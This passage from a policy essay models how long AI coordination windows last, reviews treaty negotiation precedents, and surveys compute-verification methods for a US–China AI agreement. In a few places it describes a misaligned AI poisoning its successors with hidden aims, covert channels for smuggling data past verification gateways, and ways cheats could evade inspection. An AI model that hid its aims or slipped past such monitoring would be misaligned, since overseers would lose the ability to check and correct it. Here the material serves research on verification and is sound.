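This can reverse the order in which two capabilities arrive. Suppose the auditor is six months of progress behind the dangerous capability. At the reference pace, someone would have to bring the auditor forward by more than six months for it to arrive first. At m = 10, the gap lasts only 18 days, so bringing it forward by three weeks is enough.

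A and B would then have the auditor for about three days before the danger arrived, which is far too short for a treaty. Getting the auditor three weeks earlier would lengthen the window by three weeks at any pace of progress. The same holds in the accelerating example, where a window that opens at m = 2 with a two-year lead lasts seven months. Bringing the auditor forward by ten months, to m = 1, increases the lead to about 3.2 years and lengthens the window by the same ten months, to 17 months.

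When AI progress is faster, a tool built on an older model also falls further behind the newest ones. An auditor built on a three-month-old model is three months of progress behind at m = 1 and thirty months behind at m = 10. If A forged its records with its newest system, the auditor would have to detect forgeries made by a system far more capable than itself. Its reliability would therefore partly depend on how quickly it is updated to newer models.

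Small accelerations matter more in a fast takeoff mainly when they remove delays that don't shrink as AI improves. Suppose engineers collect examples of falsified research logs so that a weaker model can do the auditing. The examples lower the capability that the auditor needs by, say, three months' worth of progress. At m = 10, AI would have made that progress in nine days anyway, so the examples make the auditor available nine days sooner. Removing a six-week wait for a security approval, by contrast, makes it available six weeks sooner at any pace of progress.

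Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes how a push to build a tool sooner can end up making little difference. Companies may have been about to do the same work, cheaper automation may soon let anyone repeat it, or a new kind of model may make it obsolete. A temporary gain can still be decisive if it comes at a crucial time. For example, the market might need a year or two to catch up with a deliberate push, and a 14-month window could close before then. Forethought also expects negotiation tools to have little effect on the pace of AI research, so building them sooner should not raise m enough to cancel the gain.

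### Whether there is a lead at all

Nobody has measured G. Doing so would require knowing how capable AI must be before an auditor is reliable and how capable it must be before it can bring about the point of no return, and both thresholds are guesses.

Ord points out that AI capability has no natural scale. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings but exponentially in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Counting the lead in years avoids this problem, because changing the scale does not change the dates on which two capabilities would arrive at the reference pace, and so does not change G. But using a single number still means assuming that abilities advance together. If AI's coding improves much faster than its judgement, as METR's tests suggest, an auditor that needs judgement could arrive after a danger that needs mostly code.

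The lead also differs from tool to tool. Forethought's design sketches put facilitation well ahead of confidential monitoring, so counting the lead from the first useful facilitator would make A and B's position look much better than it is.

A more serious possibility is that G is close to zero. An auditor must read enormous records, notice what is missing and see through deception. An AI that breaks into computers or deceives its developers needs many of the same skills, so one new general model might be able to do both. If G is zero, the window is zero however slow the takeoff is, unless the slower pace also gives people time to build the auditor on weaker models.

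In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that a positive lead would put the world in a "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to greatly improve people's ability to handle AI risk but cannot yet disempower humanity. He isn't sure that people will get to use such a period, and he especially doubts that it would last long.

Carlsmith gives a reason to hope that coordination tools have a larger lead than other protections, which is that helping people reach agreements may require less capability than doing research on how to make advanced AI safe. The far edge of the sweet spot also depends on defences. With better computer security or monitoring, which AI can help build, an AI would have to be more capable before it could take over, so A and B could increase G without improving the auditor. But the near edge can move too, since a model's useful abilities don't help until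 people manage to draw them out.

G may also change during the takeoff. Li and colleagues model a lab that gives a fixed share of its AI workforce to oversight, meaning safety research and monitoring, and the rest to making AI more capable. Whether oversight keeps up or falls hopelessly behind as the explosion nears its end depends on how well each kind of research responds to extra labour and how quickly its ideas get harder to find. The size of the share changes this outcome only in the exact borderline case, though a larger share can still provide useful time before then. Li and colleagues caution that the ratio of oversight to capability is a rough measure of safety. If auditing is the harder kind of research to speed up, a comfortable lead at the start could disappear by the time A and B need it.

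### When the window really closes

The formulas so far end the window on the *capability date*, when an AI system can first do the dangerous thing. A and B lose their chance only on the *effect date*, when someone or something has used the capability and the result can no longer be undone. If D is the number of months between the two dates, the constant-pace formula becomes

window = 12G/m + D months

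With G = 2 and m = 10, the lead contributes 2.4 months. If the harm takes another six months to bring about, the window lasts 8.4 months, and most of it comes from D. Even if G were zero, A and B would still have six months.

D is long when the harm depends on experiments and supply chains, which may slow even superhuman AI. Regulation delays a drug company much more than it delays a terrorist, and hacking may require almost no physical work.

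D may even be negative if people count it from the day they see harm. Chan and colleagues describe a misaligned AI system that "poisons" the development of its successors, so that they share its hidden aims. The point of no return could then come when a lab trains one of those successors, months before anything visibly goes wrong. A and B would still be negotiating over an outcome they could no longer change.

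A and B also cannot assume that D will stay the same. It holds steady only while people and physical processes set the pace, and in a fast takeoff AI might take over some of that work.

The speed of the takeoff therefore doesn't determine by itself how much time people will have. At the reference pace, a lead of three months of progress gives a window of three months. At a steady threefold pace, a two-year lead gives eight months, so A and B would be better off in the faster world. A slow takeoff also leaves them exposed for longer if the danger arrives before the tools. An auditor that trails by a year of progress arrives twelve months late at m = 1 and five weeks late at m = 10, although more dangerous capabilities may arrive during those five weeks. Speed matters most once progress is accelerating before the tools arrive. With T at 20 months and an auditor that arrives at m = 5, A and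 B have at most four months if harm quickly follows the capability.

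## How long it takes to reach an agreement

Let A be the United States and B be China, which host most of the leading AI developers. On the assumptions used so far, their window for coordination lasts between a few weeks and about a year and a half. They need to reach an agreement before an auditor can check whether they are complying with it. Past agreements between states on dangerous technologies show how long negotiations can take.

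### From alarm to a treaty in force

A treaty passes through five stages, beginning with recognition, when officials come to believe that a danger is serious enough to justify giving something up. Guest (2023), in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, calls this turning point a *risk awareness moment*. After it, the relevant people are so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures, costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, become possible, though governments may still not take them. Policy elites, lab staff and the general public can each have their own moment, and some groups may never have one.

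Governments then have to open talks, which means deciding who takes part, where they meet and what they may discuss. This can take years, because the easiest way for a government to avoid a deal on a subject is to refuse to discuss it.

Once talks open, negotiators define what the agreement restricts, set the limits, and decide how to check that parties comply with them and what happens when one doesn't. They put disputed wording in square brackets, and the text is ready once they have resolved all of it.

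Signing a treaty commits a country's leaders politically, and a state that has signed should not act against the treaty's purpose. The full obligations start only when the treaty enters into force, after enough parties have approved it at home. In the United States, approval requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Governments can avoid the wait by making a less formal agreement, or by following a treaty's terms before it enters into force. Guest thinks there is at least a 40% chance that an AI agreement would start out less formal than a treaty.

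The table gives the stages for six treaties. The recognition dates are judgement calls.

| Treaty | Recognition | Talks open | Final text | Signature | Entry into force | Talks to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | March 1954 | 31 Oct 1958 | 25 July 1963 | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 4.8 years |
| INF | Oct 1977 | 30 Nov 1981 | 24 Nov 1987 | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 6.0 years |
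| START I | Before 1969 | 29 June 1982 | 17 July 1991 | 31 July 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | 9.1 years |
| New START | Before 1969 | 19 May 2009 | 26 March 2010 | 8 April 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | 11 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | June 1925 | March 1980 | 3 Sept 1992 | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 12.8 years |
| Montreal Protocol | June 1974 | Dec 1986 | 16 Sept 1987 | 16 Sept 1987 | 1 Jan 1989 | 9.5 months |

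In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread fallout over Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, which made nuclear testing a worldwide issue. In October 1977 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pressed NATO about the nuclear imbalance in Europe, and the INF Treaty later removed a whole class of missiles there. The two START treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons, which Washington and Moscow had been negotiating over since 1969. In 1925 states banned the use of chemical weapons but not their manufacture. The Montreal Protocol goes back to 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer.

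The six treaties took 5.7 years on average from the opening of talks to signature, and none took less than nine months. The time before talks opened matters as much. Where recognition of the problem has a clear date, formal talks began at least four years later. The Montreal Protocol had the shortest talks, but they began more than twelve years after the problem was recognized.

### What made the quick ones quick

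The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished negotiating the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days, in Moscow in July 1963. They had been negotiating since 1958, mostly about a ban on all nuclear tests, but could not agree on inspections. Underground tests are hard to tell from earthquakes, and in early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil while the Soviet Union would accept at most three. They resolved this by leaving out underground tests. Each side could detect tests in the air, in space or under water without entering the other's territory, and the Americans and British had already proposed a text for such a ban in August 1962. The Cuban Missile Crisis two months later had frightened both sides into wanting a deal.

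The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground tests, which were hard to verify, and the superpowers went on testing underground for decades. Two countries could also sign an AI agreement quickly by leaving out whatever they cannot yet check. But that would mean leaving out research inside private data centres, which is what they want to slow.

New START is the most encouraging precedent for an agreement between two rivals. Both presidents wanted a treaty, and the negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection rules from START I. They still missed their deadline, START I's expiry in December 2009, by four months. The treaty took about 20 months from the first round of talks to entry into force, slightly longer than the whole acceleration in the example based on Chan and colleagues' numbers.

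The Montreal Protocol also built on an earlier text, a framework convention that governments signed in Vienna in March 1985. The convention contained almost no obligations but gave them a forum. Two months later, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Only a few large companies made the gases that damage ozone, and DuPont, the biggest producer, publicly supported international limits in 1986. The first cuts were modest, but the protocol allowed its members to tighten them by vote without ratifying a new treaty each time. An agreement on AI would need a similar procedure, because any cap that A and B write down will soon be out of date.

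Talks on the INF Treaty stalled for years. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, and negotiations did not resume until March 1985. In February 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting that the deal also limit American missile defence, and the two sides signed nine months later. The terms were close to what Ronald Reagan had proposed in 1981. Even if an AI mediator could have found those terms on the first day of talks, the treaty would still have had to wait for a Soviet leader who wanted it.

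After it is signed, a treaty can take years more to enter into force. START I took more than three years because the Soviet Union broke up and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet missiles on their land, had to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, which took almost four years.

### The talks that are missing from the table

The table includes only treaties that succeeded, so it makes agreement look faster and more likely than it is. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. States began negotiating inspections for the treaty banning biological weapons in 1995, but the talks ended when the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force because some of the required states have not ratified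 it.

A list of treaties understates how long it takes to reach an agreement, because it leaves out talks that haven't produced one. Suppose ten sets of talks begin in the same year. Four end in a treaty, after four years on average, and thirteen years later the other six have collapsed or are still going. The list would give an average of four years, even though most of the talks had produced no treaty after thirteen. Guest looked for data on how often proposed agreements get made and found none. He is more than 90% confident that nobody has published a good dataset.

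A and B can use the average time to reach an agreement to plan for how long their talks will take if they succeed. The average is little help in predicting whether the talks will succeed, and a fast takeoff gives A and B less time to try again after a failure.

### What forecasters expected in 2023

Guest, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on limits to dangerous training runs. He called the imagined agreement CHARTS. He began with five groups of past agreements and gave each a weight.

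| Past agreements | Weight | Mean time in years |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian deals on strategic nuclear arms | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements to cover a key category of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Those that a great power proposed and that concern security | 30% | 3.2 |

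The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest lowered this estimate to about four years, with a 90% range of two to eight, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to hurry. He acknowledged that they might instead delay to learn which safety measures work best.

Without the nuclear inspection agreements, the average falls to 3.3 years. Guest measured the time for these agreements from the day a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the day its inspection agreement entered into force, which may include years when nobody was in a hurry. However, the groups overlap, and the averages cover only concluded agreements.

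Guest's four-year estimate runs from a risk awareness moment to signature, while most of his data starts with formal talks or a first written proposal. He assumed that governments would go from alarm to talks within months. That step took at least four years in the table of six treaties, so this is probably his most optimistic assumption. Leaders who expect a catastrophe soon might well move faster than leaders did in the 1950s, but there is no example of this.

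His forecast of four years applies only if serious US–China negotiations happen. He gave those only a 40% chance, even after risk awareness moments among elites and the public in both countries and a hard push by advocates. He multiplied a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would first agree among themselves on what they wanted by a 70% chance that they would then start serious talks with China.

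Guest thought it 70% likely that, within six months of signing, the agreement would be fully in force or the two countries would informally be following most of it. Of the six treaties in the table, only the Partial Test Ban and INF treaties entered into force within six months, and the median is about 13 months. But informal compliance is much easier to achieve. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979 and never brought it into force, but they kept to most of its limits until 1986.

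A 2023 follow-up by the Bristol AI Safety Centre asked whether there would be enough time. Its author first guessed that an agreement would take one to two years from a risk awareness moment, perhaps with a deal in principle first and the details later, but relied on Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had studied the question for longer. The follow-up restates Guest's 70% as the chance of legal force, a stronger claim than he made.

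The Bristol author put the chance of a risk awareness moment among policy elites by 2026 at 60%, and the chance that there would be time for the agreement at 40% or more. The 40% depended on a review of forecasts whose median date for *transformative AI*, meaning AI that could push world economic growth above 20% a year, was 2045. The author thought an agreement might lose its value about two years before transformative AI arrives, because economies would by then depend on AI too heavily to restrict it. On those dates, awareness in 2026 leads to signature in 2030, 13 years before the agreement might lose its value. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the agreement might lose its value in 2026, four years before anyone signs it.

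Few people who follow the labs would now plan around 2045. Chan and colleagues tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI will handle research projects that take people months. That would fall short of transformative AI, but it suggests that transformative AI may come much sooner than 2045. The Bristol author was openly sceptical of short timelines, and most of the 40% depends on that scepticism.

### Where the talks stand

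Governments have talked longest about weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, any of which can block a decision. After 13 years, they agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. They did not commit to binding rules, though António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on such rules to start in 2026.

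Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the word "elaborate" got there. He belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his account is partisan. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets. On Friday the majority began giving ground, and by about two in the morning on Saturday the proposal was to "negotiate" an "instrument" whose legal force would be decided later. The Russian delegation reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both were gone.

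Treaty talks are slow even when everyone cooperates, partly because delegations meet rarely. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the chair's draft plan set aside 15 days of negotiation in 2027 and 15 in 2028, or about 4% of the calendar. Seven countries had asked for 25 days and a finished draft in 2027. A worried government could fix the schedule in a week, and delegations that met every working day would get through the 30 days in six weeks. The Moscow talks of 1963 were quick partly because the delegations met often.

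A and B would avoid the vetoes of 126 other countries by negotiating only with each other. But A is the United States, which was one of the governments resisting binding rules in Geneva, and talks between the two would not bypass its own resistance.

Washington and Beijing began talking to each other about AI in 2026. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' versions. The White House text refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, and schedules the next exchange "by" November. The Chinese text refers to AI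 and schedules the exchange "in" November. Such differences do no harm in a promise to talk, but in a treaty that capped AI research, the choice between "super intelligence" and "AI" could decide which data centres were covered.

Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence, though Trump did not define it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the next day that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has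 explained how that would work. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Washington tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

Two months from a first dialogue to agreed guardrails is fast by any standard in the table, but neither A nor B has had to give anything up yet. The closest precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The hotline was useful, but it did not limit any weapons. In terms of the five stages, A and B have started talking but have not started negotiating limits on AI development.

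That step is hard, according to the London policy institute Chatham House, because the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to bind them through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. China, for its part, cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its models and training methods. Chatham House concludes that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both governments at present. Guest thinks a risk awareness moment in only one country could be sufficient, because that country might offer the other something in exchange for an agreement. The Shenzhen talks also covered about $60 billion of tariff cuts, so the two governments already have things to trade.

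Other governments have called for more. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. The signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

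In the same week, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on AI. Seven weeks later nine governments, this time including Britain, France and Japan, signed the Paris Declaration with nine companies (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories promise a common framework for testing models and agree to explore whether a mechanism for sharing news of incidents would help. Leaders can evidently produce a joint text in weeks when it binds nobody and the two largest AI powers do not take part.

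The Bristol author gave a 60% chance of a risk awareness moment by 2026. Whether these events amount to one depends on whose awareness counts. Most of the triggers listed in the follow-up have happened. AI agents broke into an outside company, capabilities jumped, and the heads of the biggest labs endorsed going slower. But Guest's test is whether extreme measures have become possible among policy elites in the United States or China, and neither government has proposed a limit that would require sacrifice. The signatories of the September call seem closer, though they too asked only to "explore" an institution. The forecast therefore seems to have come true for some groups, but not for the policy elites who would decide on such measures.

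If September 2026 turns out to be the moment, Guest's four-year estimate would put an agreement in September 2030, with a 90% range of 2028 to 2034. The Bristol author guesses that it would come between September 2027 and September 2028.

Guest thought the most likely route, at about 50%, was for the United States and its allies to agree informally on their aims and then approach China together, partly because China would not want a deal that left out countries such as Britain. He put the chance of a purely bilateral deal at 30%. So far the United States has talked to China directly, while its allies have drafted texts without the United States. That might suit the bilateral route, but the allies' drafts lack the US signature they would need to be useful in talks with China.

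### The recognition lag

Talks can start only when officials know there is something to discuss, and with AI they find out late. Labs use new systems in their own research before selling them. Outsiders then need evidence, which may come from a product, a leak or an accident, and officials must believe it. The *recognition lag* is the time between a change inside a company and officials believing the evidence of it.

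METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how long the lag can be. Its estimate that the pace of progress there had doubled came out about a year after the faster pace began. METR had access that no government department is known to have had, so a department relying on public information might have needed longer.

The lag before governments start talks can be long even when nobody is hiding anything. British scientists in Antarctica had been recording low ozone since at least 1980 and published their findings in 1985. Governments opened talks on the Montreal Protocol at the end of 1986. ChatGPT became famous within weeks of its release in November 2022, but governments didn't hold their first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, until a year later, and it produced a non-binding declaration.

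Accidents shorten the lag. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and the 22 leaders cited AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real systems in their call that September. But a speedup in AI research does not by itself cause an accident like this, so governments could miss it, even though it is the change that most affects how long coordination tools can help.

In the accelerating example, the pace of progress goes to infinity after 20 months. At month 18, progress is ten times as fast as at the start and two months remain. Officials whose information is six months old see the pace of month 12, which was 2.5 times the starting pace. If they take it as current, they will think they have eight months, which is long enough to make an ordinary round of diplomacy look sensible. Their estimate will be six months too long, the same as the lag in their information.

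The lag before officials recognise the danger uses up part of the window only if the tools arrive before anyone is alarmed. A window that opens at twice the starting pace with a two-year lead lasts seven months. If officials recognise the danger six months after the auditor becomes usable, A and B have one month left for everything else. If A and B are already negotiating when the auditor becomes usable, they have all seven months.

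One government may also recognize the risk from AI without the other knowing. Guest points out that a government might play down how worried it has become, for example to avoid setting off a race. If government A did this, government B would conclude that A won't make concessions for a deal, and wouldn't offer one. A private AI mediator could help, since each side could tell the mediator how worried it is without telling the other. But both would have to agree to use one, and asking for a mediator on AI risk would show that a government is worried.

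The Shenzhen and Washington understandings and the Paris Declaration could all shorten the lag a little. The US–China channel is for incidents. The Paris signatories also want to share "precursor signals of serious harm", which could include a lab's research suddenly doubling in speed. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but neither they nor the governments have yet defined which signals count.

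## How long it takes to put verification in place

If A and B sign a cap on AI research, each has to check whether the other is keeping it. The AI auditor from the opening example reads the records a lab hands over, so A and B also need evidence that the records match what the lab's chips did and that the lab has no chips elsewhere. Inspectors could collect some of this evidence within months of signing, but the rest depends on devices that engineers haven't finished designing.

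### What inspectors have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, base verification on computing power. Electricity has too many other uses to reveal much about AI, and an algorithm fits on a memory stick, but chips are physical objects that people can count. They cover only large-scale use, which they define as thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. Each country declares which large clusters it owns and what it does with them. The other country then has to check four claims:

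- The declared work is what the owner says it is.
- That work follows the rules.
- The declared data centres do no other large-scale work.
- The country has no large data centre, or scattered collection of chips, that it failed to declare.

A cheat will lie about whichever claim is hardest to check. Suppose inspectors would catch a false description 90% of the time, a rule-breaking model 80% of the time, unreported work in a known data centre 70% of the time, and a hidden data centre 30% of the time. A determined violator would build the hidden data centre, so the regime would catch only about 30% of violations. Spending a year to raise the detection rate for false descriptions from 90% to 99% would not change that. But inspectors can work on all four claims at once, so the total time depends on the slowest check rather than the sum of all four.

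### Six layers, from soonest to latest

Baker and colleagues describe six *layers* of verification. Each is a family of methods that could settle all four claims by itself if fully developed, so a regime with several layers has backups.

| Layer | How it works | What takes the time | Works with existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Agreeing on access and protection | Yes |
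| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Agreeing on the scope of questions | Yes |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Redirecting existing work | Yes |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange | Design, testing, manufacture, installation | Partly |
| Analogue sensors | Meters compare power use with the declared work | Unsolved analysis, then manufacture and installation | Yes |
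| Security features in chips | Chips produce signed logs of what they ran | New designs, trusted suppliers, replacement | Often not |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, because nobody has to invent or manufacture anything. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, and hiding a large forbidden project means keeping a group of similar size quiet. In a whistleblower programme, staff could see in confidence some of what their employer has told the other country. They would also regularly meet that country's inspectors in person, which would make it harder for their employer to silence them. Intelligence agencies don't need the other country's permission.

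Nobody knows how well these layers would work. A government could confine a violation to a few vetted people and keep them under surveillance. A fast takeoff makes this easier, because a lab whose researchers are mostly AI systems employs fewer people who could reveal the violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems that work as engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A violator could train that behaviour away, but whoever did the training could also reveal the violation.

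A network tap sits on a cable and records a fingerprint of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspecting country keeps the fingerprints and the lab keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick fingerprints at random and ask the lab to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If a lab misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching it, however many records there are. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use this calculation in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* to argue that inspectors don't need to examine everything.

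How long it takes to install network taps depends on where they go. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, and taps on the links between chips roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. Operators would probably have to install the taps between chips in phases and record only samples, because the traffic is so heavy. Optical fibre is easier to tap because a simple splitter can divert part of the light. Copper cables need new electronics from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and it would take at least a year before manufacturing could start. Tapping every link between chips would also require some redesigned hardware.

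Inspectors would use analogue sensors to compare a cluster's power use with the power its declared work should need. They can attach meters to chips already in use, but they can't yet predict the right figure precisely enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that 10,000 H100 chips (an Nvidia model used as a common unit) need about 10 megawatts. At a site with a million of them drawing 1,000 megawatts, a 5% error in the prediction would leave 50 megawatts unexplained, enough to power 50,000 chips. Reducing the error might require a sensor on every chip, which means making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be quicker but would leave more room to cheat.

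**Features inside the chips.** Chips that log their own activity could reveal the most, but they would take the longest to put in place. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced some of the necessary features, but attackers have often broken such features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security component. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A would also have to trust chips from suppliers that B might control. According to the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, decades of arms-control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both sides trusted.

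### What the published estimates measure

The best-known estimate comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They conclude that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their summary table rates such rules as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious work.

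The scheme would require engineers to install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres, and both countries to check every part of one shared data centre. A lab could send confidential records to the shared site, and the inspecting country would receive only the result of an agreed test. Both sides could then trust the result without seeing each other's secrets.

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a hard case, in which developers can train large models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, militaries use AI for secret work and a treaty covers even that work. A deal that exempted military systems might be ready sooner, though each side would worry about what the other had reclassified as military.

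The estimate of a few years counts from the start of a serious effort, not from today. In 2024 funders granted $4.1 million for one leading type of verification hardware, and in 2025 they announced another $2–10 million for a wider group of hardware projects, some of them unrelated to verification. Baker and colleagues cite this funding as a partial exception to a general lack of work on the problem. Even the highest total, $14.1 million, would buy fewer than 500 H100s at $30,000 each.

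Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach a more mixed conclusion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. They estimate that most of the verification methods they catalogued need years of research, but that inspectors with access to data centres could count chips and set up cameras immediately. They also estimate that a secure processor for monitoring AI chips could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. It would sit beside an AI chip, record what the chip does, and destroy the chip if somebody tampered with the enclosure.

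Countries can often give each other's inspectors access instead of waiting for new verification technology. For example, a country that lets foreign engineers walk through its data centres doesn't need chips that can prove their own location. How long it takes to put verification in place therefore depends partly on how much intrusion each side will tolerate, and frightened governments might tolerate more.

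*AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 but does not predict that they will. The plan allows one to two years to develop verification that works without trust, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). That is shorter than the Oxford estimate, but the plan assumes that both governments have already decided to act.

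In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya writes that installation should take even less time, weeks or months. This is a requirement he sets for a good design, and nobody has measured how long installation takes. He chooses off-the-shelf parts largely to meet this requirement, since new AI hardware has lead times of years.

### What engineers have built so far

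By late 2026, verification work had moved from diagrams to racks of chips, but not much further. Cankaya and colleagues presented a detailed plan for a gateway between a data centre and the internet. It would remove places where a lab could hide messages, such as the timing of data packets, and fingerprint the remaining traffic. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of the speed of one standard data-centre link, but commercial hardware already does similar processing at full speed.

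The gateway also has a leak that Cankaya and colleagues can't yet close. AI models choose words with some randomness, and a lab could encode secrets in those choices. The researchers calculate a worst case of about 40 megabits a second for a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making models give exactly repeatable answers would stop most of the leak, and some developers have already done this with little loss of speed.

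Two companies are testing verification equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that puts network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns some of the chips' work to check it. At Lucid Computing's testbed, a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment, controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. Amodo's account, written in the summer of 2026, includes no results from either project. The developers of *Fides*, an open-source testbed, report that Amodo has graded the 17 strands of engineering its approach needs, with four active, six not started and seven off track.

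Lawfare describes an earlier, successful demonstration in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined showed how the parties to a test could inspect each other's code. It was a small version of the Oxford scheme's shared data centre. The conditions were easier, however, because Britain and Anthropic weren't trying to deceive each other. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the chip features used in such tests.

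Baker and colleagues recommend building pilots, having world-class experts try to defeat them, and only then manufacturing at scale. Skipping the expert attacks to save time would be a mistake, because if engineers found a flaw after fitting a million taps, A and B would have to replace them while an agreement depended on them.

Testing also shows what false alarms look like. A fingerprint can fail to match because somebody cheated, a memory chip failed or the checking software made a mistake. If A treats every mismatch as cheating, the agreement soon collapses, but if A accepts every excuse, B can cheat and blame a fault. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to learn the usual faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate other mismatches.

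Amodo cites a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment. Washington and Moscow agreed in December 1987 to try out ways of measuring each other's underground nuclear tests. Scientists carried out the measurements in August and September 1988, and the two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990. The experiment took nine months to arrange, and the rules took nearly two more years, even though both sides had decades of experience with the underlying science.

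### Why inspectors arrive long after their offices open

A and B also need people to do the inspecting. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties with many parties used an international body in 47% of cases, about ten times as often as two-party treaties did. International bodies relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did.

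Governments can found an international body quickly, but putting it to work takes much longer. They signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and a preparatory commission was working in The Hague within weeks. The commission spent four years writing procedures, buying equipment and training inspectors for the future Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The inspectors carried out their first inspections in June 1997, about five weeks after the treaty entered into force. Setting up an office takes a vote and a budget, but the inspectors also needed a legal right to enter factories, and most of the wait was for that right.

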